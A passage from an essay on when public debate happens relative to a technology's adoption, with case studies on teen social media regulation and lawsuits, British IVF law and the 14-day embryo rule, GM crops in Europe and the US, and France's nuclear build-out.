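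The early results are modest. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Early insights from eSafety’s comprehensive evaluation project*, a study following over 4,000 children and families, reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from 85.9% to 81.5%, in the share using social media with or without an account. The smaller fall is unsurprising because the law restricts accounts rather than viewing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that parents also became less aware of their children's habits.

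A smaller survey suggests that little changed later. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Although 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created at least one, and their daily use resembled that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

The regulator blames the platforms' weak age checks. In October the communications minister announced legal action against five of the platforms, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). These results show that the rule has not yet kept most children off social media, but not whether keeping them off would improve their mental health.

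### The American trials

Congress passed no comparable law. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Technology companies lobbied against it, and civil liberties groups feared it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

Change came through the courts instead. Plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

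Some critics of Meta also dislike this approach. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls it "a terrible company" but warns against celebrating the verdicts. One objection to the design theory is that endless scrolling holds people only if they like the content, so a claim about design may actually be a claim about speech.

The August 2026 agreement between Meta and 51 attorneys general would change the product more than any verdict has. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Unless a parent lifted the restrictions, users under 18 would be limited to two hours a day and would have no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They would no longer see like counts, and an independent auditor would monitor compliance. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion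 over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopted similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

The wider dispute is not settled. Meta is contesting the verdicts, Australia is preparing to enforce its age limit in court, and thousands of lawsuits by American families and school districts continue, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes.

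### How much of the delay was ignorance?

The debate over social media and mental health came late partly because people did not yet know about the harm. Nobody could have tested the like button before 2009, and girls' reported distress rose mainly after 2011. An informed public debate about that harm probably could not have begun much before the early 2010s, when most teenagers already used social media.

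It explains much less of what happened afterwards. Facebook could measure emotional effects by 2012, but it had commercial reasons not to look for results that might reduce use. A company that limited teenagers' time could also lose them to its rivals. The agreement with the states reflects this, since the daily limit would fall from two hours to one if other platforms accepted similar terms.

Ignorance does little to excuse the delays over privacy and underage accounts. Facebook had known of the FTC's objections since 2011. According to International Business Times Australia's *Social Media Age Checks*, about 80% of children under 13 got around the platforms' age limits before Australia's new rule, and many platforms did not use the detection tools they had.

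Section 230 also helped keep the public ignorant. A plaintiff whose case survives the first stage can demand a company's internal documents, and this is how Meta's unpublished experiment came to light. For years courts dismissed most such cases before plaintiffs could get that far. The design suits succeeded without a change to the wording of Section 230, so the wording was not the only obstacle. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a photo filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. If judges had treated MySpace's missing age checks as a design fault in 2008, plaintiffs might have begun to obtain internal documents when only about a quarter of American adults used social media.

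## Can debate between first use and wide use settle a dispute? IVF

Britain passed its main law on IVF in 1990, when the treatment accounted for about one birth in 700. In IVF, a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, usually after drugs have made several ripen at once. Laboratory staff fertilise the eggs with sperm in a dish, and a few days later the doctor transfers one or more embryos to the womb.

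Most of the British debate took place after the first IVF birth but long before the treatment was common. People had real cases to judge, and few clinics or patients yet depended on the outcome.

### How rare IVF was when Britain made its rules

The physiologist Robert Edwards first fertilised human eggs outside the body in 1968 and published the result in 1969, according to BioNews, a news service on fertility and genetics. Specialists soon began discussing where this might lead. *Infertility* (Graham, 2021), a chapter of a biography of the philosopher Mary Warnock, describes a symposium held in December 1972 on the law and ethics of donor insemination and embryo transfer. Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe told the symposium that embryo transfer would soon be available to many childless couples. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978.

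| Stage of debate | Date | Against first birth (1978) | Use at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warning (symposium) | 1972 | 6-year lead | No births |
| Public controversy | From 1978 | Same year | First birth |
| Organised deliberation (Warnock inquiry) | 1982–84 | 4-year lag | About 40 children worldwide at the start |
| Binding decision (Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act) | 1990 | 12-year lag | 956 live births in 1988 |

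Doctors in Melbourne achieved the first IVF pregnancy in 1973, but it did not lead to a birth. If that pregnancy counts as first use, the symposium came only a year before it.

The figure of 40 is approximate, since *The beginning of becoming a human* says that Louise Brown's sister, born four years after her, was reputedly the fortieth IVF child in the world. A minister gave the 1988 figure, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. In 1988, 689,153 women gave birth in England and Wales (Hansard, 1992), so IVF's share was at most about 0.14%.

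IVF has never reached the 10% marker. It accounted for 3.2% of UK births in 2024, according to *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) by the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator that the 1990 Act created. Since most couples never need IVF, it is fairer to compare early IVF use with later IVF use than with all births. The 956 IVF births in 1988 were less than 5% of the roughly 21,400 in 2024, so Britain made its rules early by that measure too.

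### What the polls and the letters showed

Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults within two weeks of Louise Brown's birth. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93% had heard of it, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. A majority, 53%, said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The question gave one reason to oppose IVF, that it was "not natural", and one to favour it, that it let childless couples have a baby. Neither concerned the embryos that doctors create but do not use.

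Support was even higher in Australia. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) analysed 14 national surveys of about 1,000 people each. In 1981, 77% approved of IVF for infertile married couples. Approval fell by about eight points the next year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, but reached 86% in 2001. Fewer people approved of other uses, with 32% supporting surrogacy in 1982 and 38% supporting access to donor sperm for single women in 2000.

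The letters to the British inquiry gave the opposite impression, with opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbering supporters by 50 to one (Franklin, 2020, *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*). American and Australian polls don't measure British opinion, but a real split of 50 to one would be very surprising in such a similar country. People who object strongly are more likely to write to an inquiry, and the letters covered embryo research and surrogacy as well as IVF. An official who judged public opinion from the letters alone would probably have banned something that most people wanted.

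### How the Warnock committee reached agreement

The government set up the inquiry in July 1982 and asked Warnock to lead it. Warnock knew almost no biology. The 15 other members included a gynaecologist, a Catholic neurologist, two social workers and Anne McLaren, an expert on mammal development who taught the others how an embryo grows.

According to Graham, Warnock asked whether each practice was morally wrong and, if so, whether the law should prevent it. A practice could be morally wrong and still remain legal. For example, a ban on donor insemination would have needed informers to enforce it, and most people would have found that objectionable in itself. Warnock also came to accept the committee secretary's habit of writing "inappropriate" instead of "wrong", because people who lost the argument would accept the law more easily if nobody called them immoral.

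The committee unanimously agreed that IVF should continue under licence. It had some evidence of safety by then, since a clinic near Cambridge had treated patients from 1980 to 1983 without reporting any major birth defects. Members disagreed much more about embryo research. In *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), the committee declined to decide whether an embryo is a person and instead asked how people ought to treat it. This let members bargain over the treatment of embryos even when they would never have agreed on whether an embryo is a person.

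They did so on 9 November 1983. The first paper that day was the analysis of the hostile letters. In another, "Where to draw the line", McLaren pointed out that the "primitive streak", a band of cells that precedes the nervous system, appears at about 14 days, and argued that an embryo could not feel pain before then. An embryo can also split into identical twins until about that time. By the end of the day most members supported allowing research up to 14 days and making it a crime after that, and they confirmed this in December.

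Seven of the 16 members dissented from some part of the policy. The neurologist and the two social workers wanted no embryo research at all, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for research.

### Why a number worked better than a biological test

McLaren's reasons were biological, but the committee set the limit in days. Warnock later explained, in an interview that Franklin quotes, that any stage of development "would be disputable". Another scientist might find a more important stage, or a researcher might say that a particular embryo was developing late. A fixed number of days avoids both arguments. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". The limit is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check a laboratory's records without examining the embryo.

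The geneticist David Galton objected that the cut-off was arbitrary and that it was ridiculous to make a criminal of someone who studied a 16-day embryo. Warnock compared it to a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, which could as easily be 20 or 40 but works because people accept it. The Act also kept a biological test, requiring research to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. A dispute about biology can therefore only shorten the period.

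Scientists also gave up little by accepting the limit. The ethicist Anna Smajdor, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), points out that nobody could keep embryos alive for more than a few days when the committee chose it. Unlike the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 14-day rule stopped no experiments that scientists were ready to do. Smajdor suggests that the rule may have been less a moral constraint than a symbol that some things were off limits. She is probably right about its initial effect, which helps explain why scientists agreed so readily.

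### Six years from report to law

The committee published its report on 18 July 1984. Bishops and senior lawyers attacked it in the House of Lords that October. The MP Enoch Powell then proposed a bill that would have banned embryo research and required a minister's authority for any IVF. The Commons backed it at second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66. Fewer than half of members voted, so the margin may exaggerate the opposition to embryo research. But the bill failed only because its opponents talked until it ran out of time.

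In March 1985, before Parliament acted, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority, according to AIM25, a catalogue of London archives. It had no legal powers, but it inspected clinics and laboratories, which gave the public and MPs several years to see how licensing worked. Researchers also ran a campaign to brief MPs. When the government consulted on a statutory authority in December 1986, 70% of responses supported the Warnock model.

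The debates on the final bill coincided with news of births from IVF embryos that doctors at Hammersmith Hospital had screened for serious inherited disease before transfer. According to BioNews, the obstetrician Peter Braude calls this news a key factor in reducing hostility, because the screening clearly depended on embryo research. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow such research, and the bill became law in November.

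The inquiry alone does not seem to have settled the dispute. The committee proposed a workable compromise, but Parliament nearly rejected it, and the evidence that helped change members' minds came from using the technology.

### How a licensing body absorbed later disputes

The HFEA was the first statutory body in the world to regulate assisted conception, according to Doyle (1999). It is a *gatekeeper*, a body whose permission people need before using a technology. Clinics need its licence to offer IVF, and researchers need one to work on human embryos. Parliament sets the limits, and the HFEA decides individual cases within them. The Warnock committee had wanted the regulator to have a lay chair and a lay majority so that neither scientists nor religious groups could dominate it.

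This arrangement provided a way to handle later disputes. Franklin quotes the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who list techniques that the HFEA approved after extensive consultation. These include taking stem cells from surplus embryos, testing embryos to find a tissue match for a sick sibling, and "mitochondrial donation", which uses a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases. Jasanoff and Metzler write that none caused the uproar or deadlock of similar debates in Germany and the United States. This slightly understates the opposition, since Catholic bishops campaigned loudly against research on human-animal embryos in 2008, and Parliament had to vote on mitochondrial donation in 2015. But each dispute concerned one technique and left the regulatory system in place.

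A permanent regulator could also deal with problems that emerged once IVF was in use. The MRC Working Party on Children Conceived by In Vitro Fertilisation studied 1,581 babies for *Births in Great Britain resulting from assisted conception, 1978-87*. Major malformations were about as common as in other babies, but 23% of deliveries were multiple births, compared with 1% after natural conception. Because of these multiple births, infant mortality was twice the national average. In 1992 about 28% of births from fresh IVF were still multiple, according to HFEA (2008). The regulator began setting clinics a maximum multiple birth rate in 2009, and by 2024 the actual rate was 3.2%, mainly because doctors usually transferred one embryo at a time.

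### Where the 14-day limit stands in 2026

Scientists can now keep embryos alive to day 14, when they must by law destroy them, so the limit has begun to restrict research. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended a new legal maximum of 30 days. Researchers would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The longer period would let researchers study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and how organs begin to form. The review included a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Only Parliament can change the limit, which is still 14 days.

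Smajdor objects that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain. She adds that earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Her objection is a fair reason to distrust forecasts of benefit, but it applies less to the argument that studying days 15 to 30 of development requires observing embryos at that stage. Other critics accept the present rule but want more research on the first 14 days before any extension.

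The Act does not cover embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that resemble early embryos, so the licensing body has no power to license research on them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants Parliament to regulate them separately. It warns that Australia effectively halted this research by legally treating the models as embryos.

### The United States had its inquiry first

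American officials deliberated before the British did. From 1975 federal rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it. In 1979 the board concluded that such research could be acceptable if embryos were kept in the lab for no more than 14 days. The government did not adopt this advice, and it let the board lapse in 1980. Without the board's review, no IVF research received federal funding. Congress dropped the review requirement in 1993, but since 1996 it has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos.

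The funding bar did not stop private clinics or privately funded research. American clinics opened from the early 1980s. A 1992 law made them report their success rates, and states license their doctors, but no federal equivalent of the HFEA decides which treatments they may offer. American IVF now produces more than 100,000 babies a year, a little under 3% of births and close to the British share. The lack of a settlement therefore did little to stop people from using IVF.

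The debate left the legal status of embryos open. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF because they feared liability if embryos were destroyed. Within weeks the state passed a law to protect the clinics, and they resumed treatment. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that May that 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, while 49% considered destroying frozen embryos acceptable and 43% considered it wrong. Wide use had made IVF politically hard to ban, but people still disagreed about embryos.

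### Timing or institutions?

Early timing alone cannot explain the British settlement. The American board reported five years before Warnock, when IVF was even rarer, and proposed the same limit. Germany also passed a law in 1990, but it banned embryo research. Even in Britain, Parliament might have banned such research in 1985 if it had had a few more hours.

Britain differed because its government followed up the advice and Parliament created a body to keep making decisions. The American board could only advise, and its advice lapsed when the board ended. The German ban was binding, but it gave no regulator the power to approve research case by case as the science changed.

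Abortion complicates the comparison. The British Parliament had legalised it in 1967, and the Warnock inquiry's remit excluded it. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling had turned abortion into a national conflict, and any rule about embryos risked being drawn into it. An American equivalent of the HFEA might have been no more stable than the Ethics Advisory Board. With only three countries to compare, we cannot separate the effect of a regulator from the effect of the politics that made one possible.

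Timing probably made compromise easier. In 1984 scientists gave up nothing they could already do, and few businesses depended on the result. The proposed 30-day limit is a harder test of the British system, because researchers now want to do what the law forbids. So far they have complied with the current limit while asking Parliament to change it.

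## Does public debate inform decisions or block a technology? Genetically modified crops

Unlike IVF, which patients wanted from the start, genetically modified (GM) crops had few early supporters among the people who would eat them. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species. The first kinds that farmers planted widely either survived a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide. They saved farmers work and money but offered shoppers no benefit they could notice.

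American farmers adopted GM crops before most shoppers knew about them. In Europe, public controversy came before wide planting and largely prevented it. Some people cite the European case as proof that early debate blocks useful inventions, while others cite it as proof that the public can refuse a technology it does not want.

### Farmers first in the United States

Chinese farmers planted the first commercial GM crop, a virus-resistant tobacco, in 1992. The first GM food, the slow-softening Flavr Savr tomato, went on sale in the United States in May 1994. Mohorčich (2018) recounts in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption…* that its makers openly labelled it as genetically modified and found plenty of buyers. But their expertise was more in genetics than in transporting fruit, and the tomato never made a profit.

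GM soybeans, corn and cotton did much better. Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996, 39.9 million in 1999 and 185.1 million in 2016. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so GM crops covered less than 3% of it in 1999 and about 12% in 2016. American farmers adopted them much faster. The table combines figures from Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* and from Mohorčich.

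| Crop | GM share of US crop, about 2000 | GM share of US crop, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | Over 50% | Almost 90% |
| Cotton | Over 70% | 83% |
| Corn | 25% | 60% |

GM soybeans passed 10% of American soybean land in 1997 and 50% around 1999. In a 1999 Gallup poll, half of Americans said they had heard or read little or nothing about biotechnology, according to *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000). Most GM soy and corn was fed to animals or made into oil and syrup for processed food. The Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 that GM foods needed no special label.

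Experts had begun debating the technology two decades earlier, at the Asilomar meeting, but public controversy came after adoption. American campaigners did win some early victories by pressuring food companies. For example, restaurant chains worried about campaigns against GM french fries, and farmers stopped growing GM potatoes.

### What Europeans thought in 1996 and 1999

Surveys for the European Commission asked people whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments should encourage it. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, classed people as opponents if they considered GM food risky and answered no to the other three questions. The share of opponents among the "decided public", people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

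About half of the respondents fit none of these patterns. Among everyone surveyed, supporters fell from 32% to 21% while opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, so Europeans were losing confidence in GM food more than they were becoming firm opponents.

Opposition differed greatly between countries. The next table shows opposition among the decided public, calculated from the support figures in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

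| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| France | 46% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | 52% | 70% |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | 60% | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 53% | 37% | 52% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 35% | 52% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | 26% | 26% |

Europeans were not hostile to biotechnology in general. In 1999, large majorities of those who had an opinion supported using modified bacteria to make medicines, though many of these supporters thought it risky. Gaskell concluded that people accept risks when they see a worthwhile benefit, and that the first GM foods offered shoppers no such benefit.

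### Does more coverage turn people against a technology?

The American sociologist Allan Mazur proposed in the early 1980s that opposition to a technology grows with the amount of media coverage, even when it is balanced. Gaskell applied this idea to GM food. Mohorčich reports that Gaskell found a sharp increase in European press coverage between 1993 and 1996, before European opinion soured. European newspapers were not reliably more negative than American ones, so Gaskell argued that the amount of coverage was decisive. Even balanced coverage could increase opposition because readers learn from it that experts disagree about whether their food is safe.

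Later research has mostly gone against Mazur's hypothesis. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, compared media content directly with public reactions to biotechnology and found no support for the hypothesis. Marks (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, found that newspapers presented medical uses more favourably than agricultural ones, which matches the difference in public opinion. Newswise reports that the same research group compared two British newspapers with three American ones over 12 years and found the British coverage more negative.

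Media coverage probably made people aware of a dispute they would otherwise have missed. But the amount of coverage alone cannot explain why Europeans kept supporting GM medicines while rejecting GM food. The different benefits of GM medicines and GM food are a better explanation, and the tone of the coverage may have contributed.

### From shoppers to supermarkets to farmers

British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In the summer of 1996, a tomato paste labelled as made from "genetically altered" tomatoes outsold its competitors.

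Two other events that year changed the situation. In March the British government, after years of saying beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Then American soya began to arrive with GM and conventional beans mixed. Many processed foods contain soya, so shoppers could no longer easily tell which products had GM ingredients. Gaskell identified this loss of choice as the crucial concern about GM food.

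In 1998, Iceland Foods, a small British supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Larger rivals followed, mainly to stay competitive. Publicity about GM food peaked in February 1999 amid a dispute between scientists over the safety of experimental GM potatoes. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reported that researchers thought this dispute, though a trigger, was not necessarily the most important influence on the debate.

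Supermarkets had good reason to remove GM ingredients even if most customers did not care. Suppose that 5% of a chain's customers would shop elsewhere to avoid GM ingredients, and nobody would change shops to get them. The chain gains by removing the ingredients as long as conventional soya does not cost too much more, and the last chain to do so loses customers to all the others. A small minority can therefore determine what everyone can buy when the majority has no strong preference.

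The pressure then moved up the supply chain. A few large chains dominated European food retailing, so manufacturers could not ignore them and asked their suppliers for non-GM ingredients. Farmers outside Europe held back from planting GM crops that European buyers might refuse. The supermarkets' decisions also made shoppers more suspicious. Participants in Gaskell's focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been eating unsafe food for years.

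### The European moratorium

The European Union began requiring approval for GM crops in 1990, six years before farmers anywhere planted them on a large scale. Its rules applied to any plant made by genetic engineering, while American regulators looked mainly at the finished product. Each EU member state could object to an application or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg did so often, with help from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, and approvals stalled in 1998.

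In June 1999 five governments, including France, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. This moratorium held until 2004, although it was never a law. Since then the EU has approved many GM crops for import but hardly any for planting. Mohorčich found only one in legal cultivation, an insect-resistant corn that Spanish farmers grew on around 100,000 hectares. A 2015 law lets each country ban planting without proving that a crop is harmful. *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana* (2024) cites a count of 19 EU countries with full or partial bans.

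In Europe, therefore, public controversy and a binding decision both came before GM crops reached 10% of farmland. Neither came before first use, because Europeans had been eating GM soya since 1996. European livestock still eat millions of tonnes of it each year, and meat from these animals needs no GM label.

### GM Nation?, 2002–2003

Britain had its own voluntary moratorium, under which companies agreed not to plant GM crops commercially while the government tested how growing them affected wildlife. Ministers set up the trial programme in 1998, and protesters repeatedly attacked the fields. In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a public debate before any decision on commercial planting. The government announced the debate in May 2002, along with separate reviews of the science and the economics, according to the Royal Society's *GM Science Review* (2003).

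Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how the debate worked. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops, eight of them with people who had not been active on the issue, to find out what questions the public wanted to discuss. The main debate, called GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anyone could attend the open meetings. There were six national events, about 40 regional ones and an estimated 600 or more local ones, and perhaps 20,000 people took part. The organisers also recruited 77 people who roughly reflected the population and who met in ten closed groups, spent two weeks investigating the subject for themselves, then met again.

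The budget was £500,000, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*. That was less than £14 for each of the 36,557 feedback forms returned. The budget left no money for an evaluation, which Rowe and his colleagues offered to do without payment from the organisers.

The debate closed three days before the scientific review came out and three months before the results of the farm trials, which were published on 16 October. Participants therefore had to discuss whether to allow the crops without the evidence that the government had spent years collecting.

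The official report appeared in September 2003. The campaign group GMWatch reproduces part of it on its website in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). In a sample of the written answers, 54% of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops in Britain. Across all the forms, 8% were happy to eat GM food and 86% were not.

The closed groups shared many of the same worries but were less certain, and they wanted to delay GM crops rather than reject them permanently. After two weeks they were more concerned about long-term health effects and also more convinced of the medical benefits. This is weak evidence that learning more makes people hostile, because the groups had only 77 participants, who chose much of what they read.

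### What a representative survey found

MORI, a polling company, interviewed 1,363 people across Britain for the evaluators between 19 July and 12 September 2003. *GM Food*, its report, found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The survey repeated questions from the feedback forms, so the two sets of answers can be compared.

| View | Feedback forms | Survey |
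|---|---|---|
| Too little is known about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (cheaper food, on the forms) | 14% | 45% |

The people who filled in the forms were only slightly more worried about health than the general public, but much less willing to believe in any benefit. A minister who relied on the forms would have recognized the public's unease but wrongly concluded that most people had decided against the technology.

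Opposition in MORI's surveys also fell during 2003, from 56% in February to 46% in June and 36% in the evaluators' survey. Respondents to the last survey first answered several other questions about GM food, which may have affected the result. Even so, the national debate did not produce a large rise in opposition.

The biotechnology industry claimed that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, as McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this. The organisers checked 200 written answers and found only three with identical text. This is evidence against mass copying, though campaigners could still have urged supporters to respond in their own words. Self-selection is enough to explain why the responses on the forms differed from those in the survey.

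### Why the debate had little influence

Rowe and colleagues concluded that the participants were unrepresentative, the organisers had too little time and money, and the debate had only a minor influence on policy. The organisers were still finalising their written objectives in the month of the first workshops. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (Curry, 2003), a House of Commons committee called the debate "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for the small budget and "absurdly tight" deadline.

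Ministers instead followed the results of the farm trials, which had compared fields of weedkiller-tolerant GM crops with fields of ordinary crops. The GM beet and oilseed rape fields had fewer weeds and insects, which meant less food for birds, while the GM maize fields had more. In March 2004 ministers opposed growing the beet and rape, and approved the maize subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

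The participants therefore got much of what they wanted, but not because ministers had listened to them. Supermarkets had removed most of the British market for GM food about four years before the debate opened, so farmers had little reason to plant GM crops even if they were allowed to. Wilsdon and Willis saw GM Nation? as a reason to hold debates earlier. An earlier debate might have shown companies that shoppers wanted labels and visible benefits, but it would still have needed a way to influence them.

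### A legitimate choice or a blocked technology?

Many of the health fears now look mistaken. Major scientific academies accept that GM food is as safe as any other, according to *The state of the 'GMO' debate* (2022). Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that, on average, GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger yield gains in developing countries. Some of the most important harms of European opposition fell on people in poor countries, who had no say in it. Mohorčich notes that these countries hesitated to plant GM crops for fear of losing access to European markets.

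Defenders of Europe's choice can reply that safety was only one of the issues. People also objected to corporate control of seeds and to changing nature in this way, and no safety test could settle those objections. The farm trials showed that a crop that is safe to eat can still harm wildlife, although the cause was the weedkiller rather than the inserted gene. After BSE, it was also reasonable to distrust official assurances, and shoppers did not need a scientific reason to refuse a product that offered them no benefit.

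This supports the right to refuse GM food better than it supports keeping it from everyone else. Only about a quarter of Europeans were firm opponents in 1999. Researchers who checked shoppers' purchases in the late 2000s found that most did not actively avoid products labelled as GM. Clear labels in 1996 would have let opponents avoid GM food and let others buy it, as they had bought the tomato paste. Supermarkets might still have dropped it, but shoppers would have had less reason to feel deceived.

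Retailers and governments, not organised deliberation, blocked GM crops in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. They were responding to a public controversy that grew partly because nobody had consulted shoppers or told them what they were eating.

### Labels and gene editing

In the United States, the argument over labels came long after adoption. California's voters narrowly rejected compulsory labels in 2012. Vermont's labelling law took effect in July 2016, and Congress replaced it that month with a national one. Food companies have had to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients since January 2022, more than two decades after GM varieties covered half of American soybean land. They can do so with a scannable code. The rules exempted highly refined ingredients such as many oils and sugars, but in October 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against that exemption.

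The law changed what companies must tell people without affecting what farmers grow. Labels may even reassure shoppers. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to the rest of the country, after labels appeared there. In Europe, however, Gaskell and colleagues found little sign that the labelling rules of the early 2000s had eased people's concerns. Shoppers there seldom saw a GM label because supermarkets had already removed most GM products.

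European governments are loosening their rules for gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and often adds no foreign genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the existing GM law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants whose changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The exemption would not cover plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers. The new rules are due to apply two years after they enter into force, so the old ones still govern planting in 2026.

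England moved sooner, with a 2023 law that created a simpler route to market for similar "precision-bred" plants. The detailed rules took effect in November 2025. Scotland and Wales have kept the older system. Most people who answered the government's 2021 consultation wanted gene-edited organisms to stay under the GM rules, but ministers went ahead. GM Nation? gave ministers good reason to doubt that such responses represented the public, but not to assume that the public agreed with ministers.

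England does not require a label on food from precision-bred plants, and the EU agreement requires one only on the seed. Shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food may therefore find it as hard to identify as the mixed soya of 1996.

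## What happens when governments build before the public is asked? Nuclear power

Households cannot refuse nuclear electricity the way European shoppers could refuse to buy GM food, because power from every kind of plant reaches them through the same wires. States and utilities decide whether to build nuclear plants, so reactor orders are a useful measure of adoption alongside nuclear power's share of electricity.

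These measures can give dates many years apart. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* shows that Americans had placed 246 of their 259 reactor orders by the end of 1974, when reactors supplied only 6% of the country's electricity. A controversy that began in 1975 would have come before 10% adoption by share of electricity, but after buyers had ordered nearly all the reactors. However, they later cancelled almost half of those orders.

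### The Messmer plan

In the early 1970s France met about 70% of its energy needs with imported oil. Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, and by January the price of a barrel had risen from $2.90 to $11.65. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that France would turn to nuclear power. *Plea for Moratorium French Atomic Power Plan Produces Much Opposition* (Cornwell, 1975), a Financial Times report, describes the first instalment as 13 power stations in two years, with six or seven more to follow each year until 1980.

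There had been no open deliberation. Mohorčich (2017), in *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption*, writes that an official advisory commission raised its recommendation for those two years from 8,000 to 13,000 megawatts, apparently because 13,000 was the most French industry could build. The commission's members included the heads of the state utility, Electricité de France (EDF), and executives of firms that stood to build the plants. According to a popular rumour, the government took three days to accept the advice.

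Accounts of the long-term target differ. Mohorčich writes that Messmer promised 80 reactors over 20 years and that the government eventually built 59. Morris and Jungjohann (2015), in *French nuclear power history*, give the goals as 44 plants under construction by 1980 and 170 in operation by 2000. France missed all of these targets, but the nuclear share of its electricity rose from 3.9% in 1970 to about 75% in 1990. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* calls France's nuclear build-out the fastest ever.

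The National Assembly debated the policy on 14 May 1975, 14 months after the announcement, and the debate ended without a vote. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances* (1975) records the centrist deputy Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber complaining that the government had launched the programme, and then confirmed it that February, "still without debate". He proposed a commission, half of it members of parliament, to hold public hearings over the summer.

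The industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, conceded that until recently too small a circle of experts had discussed nuclear power. He promised to publish more information and to consult the regions about 36 possible sites. But he rejected calls for a moratorium, arguing that a pause of a few years would only stop France from gaining experience. He also denied that the debate came too late, since the government had made no commitments beyond 1977.

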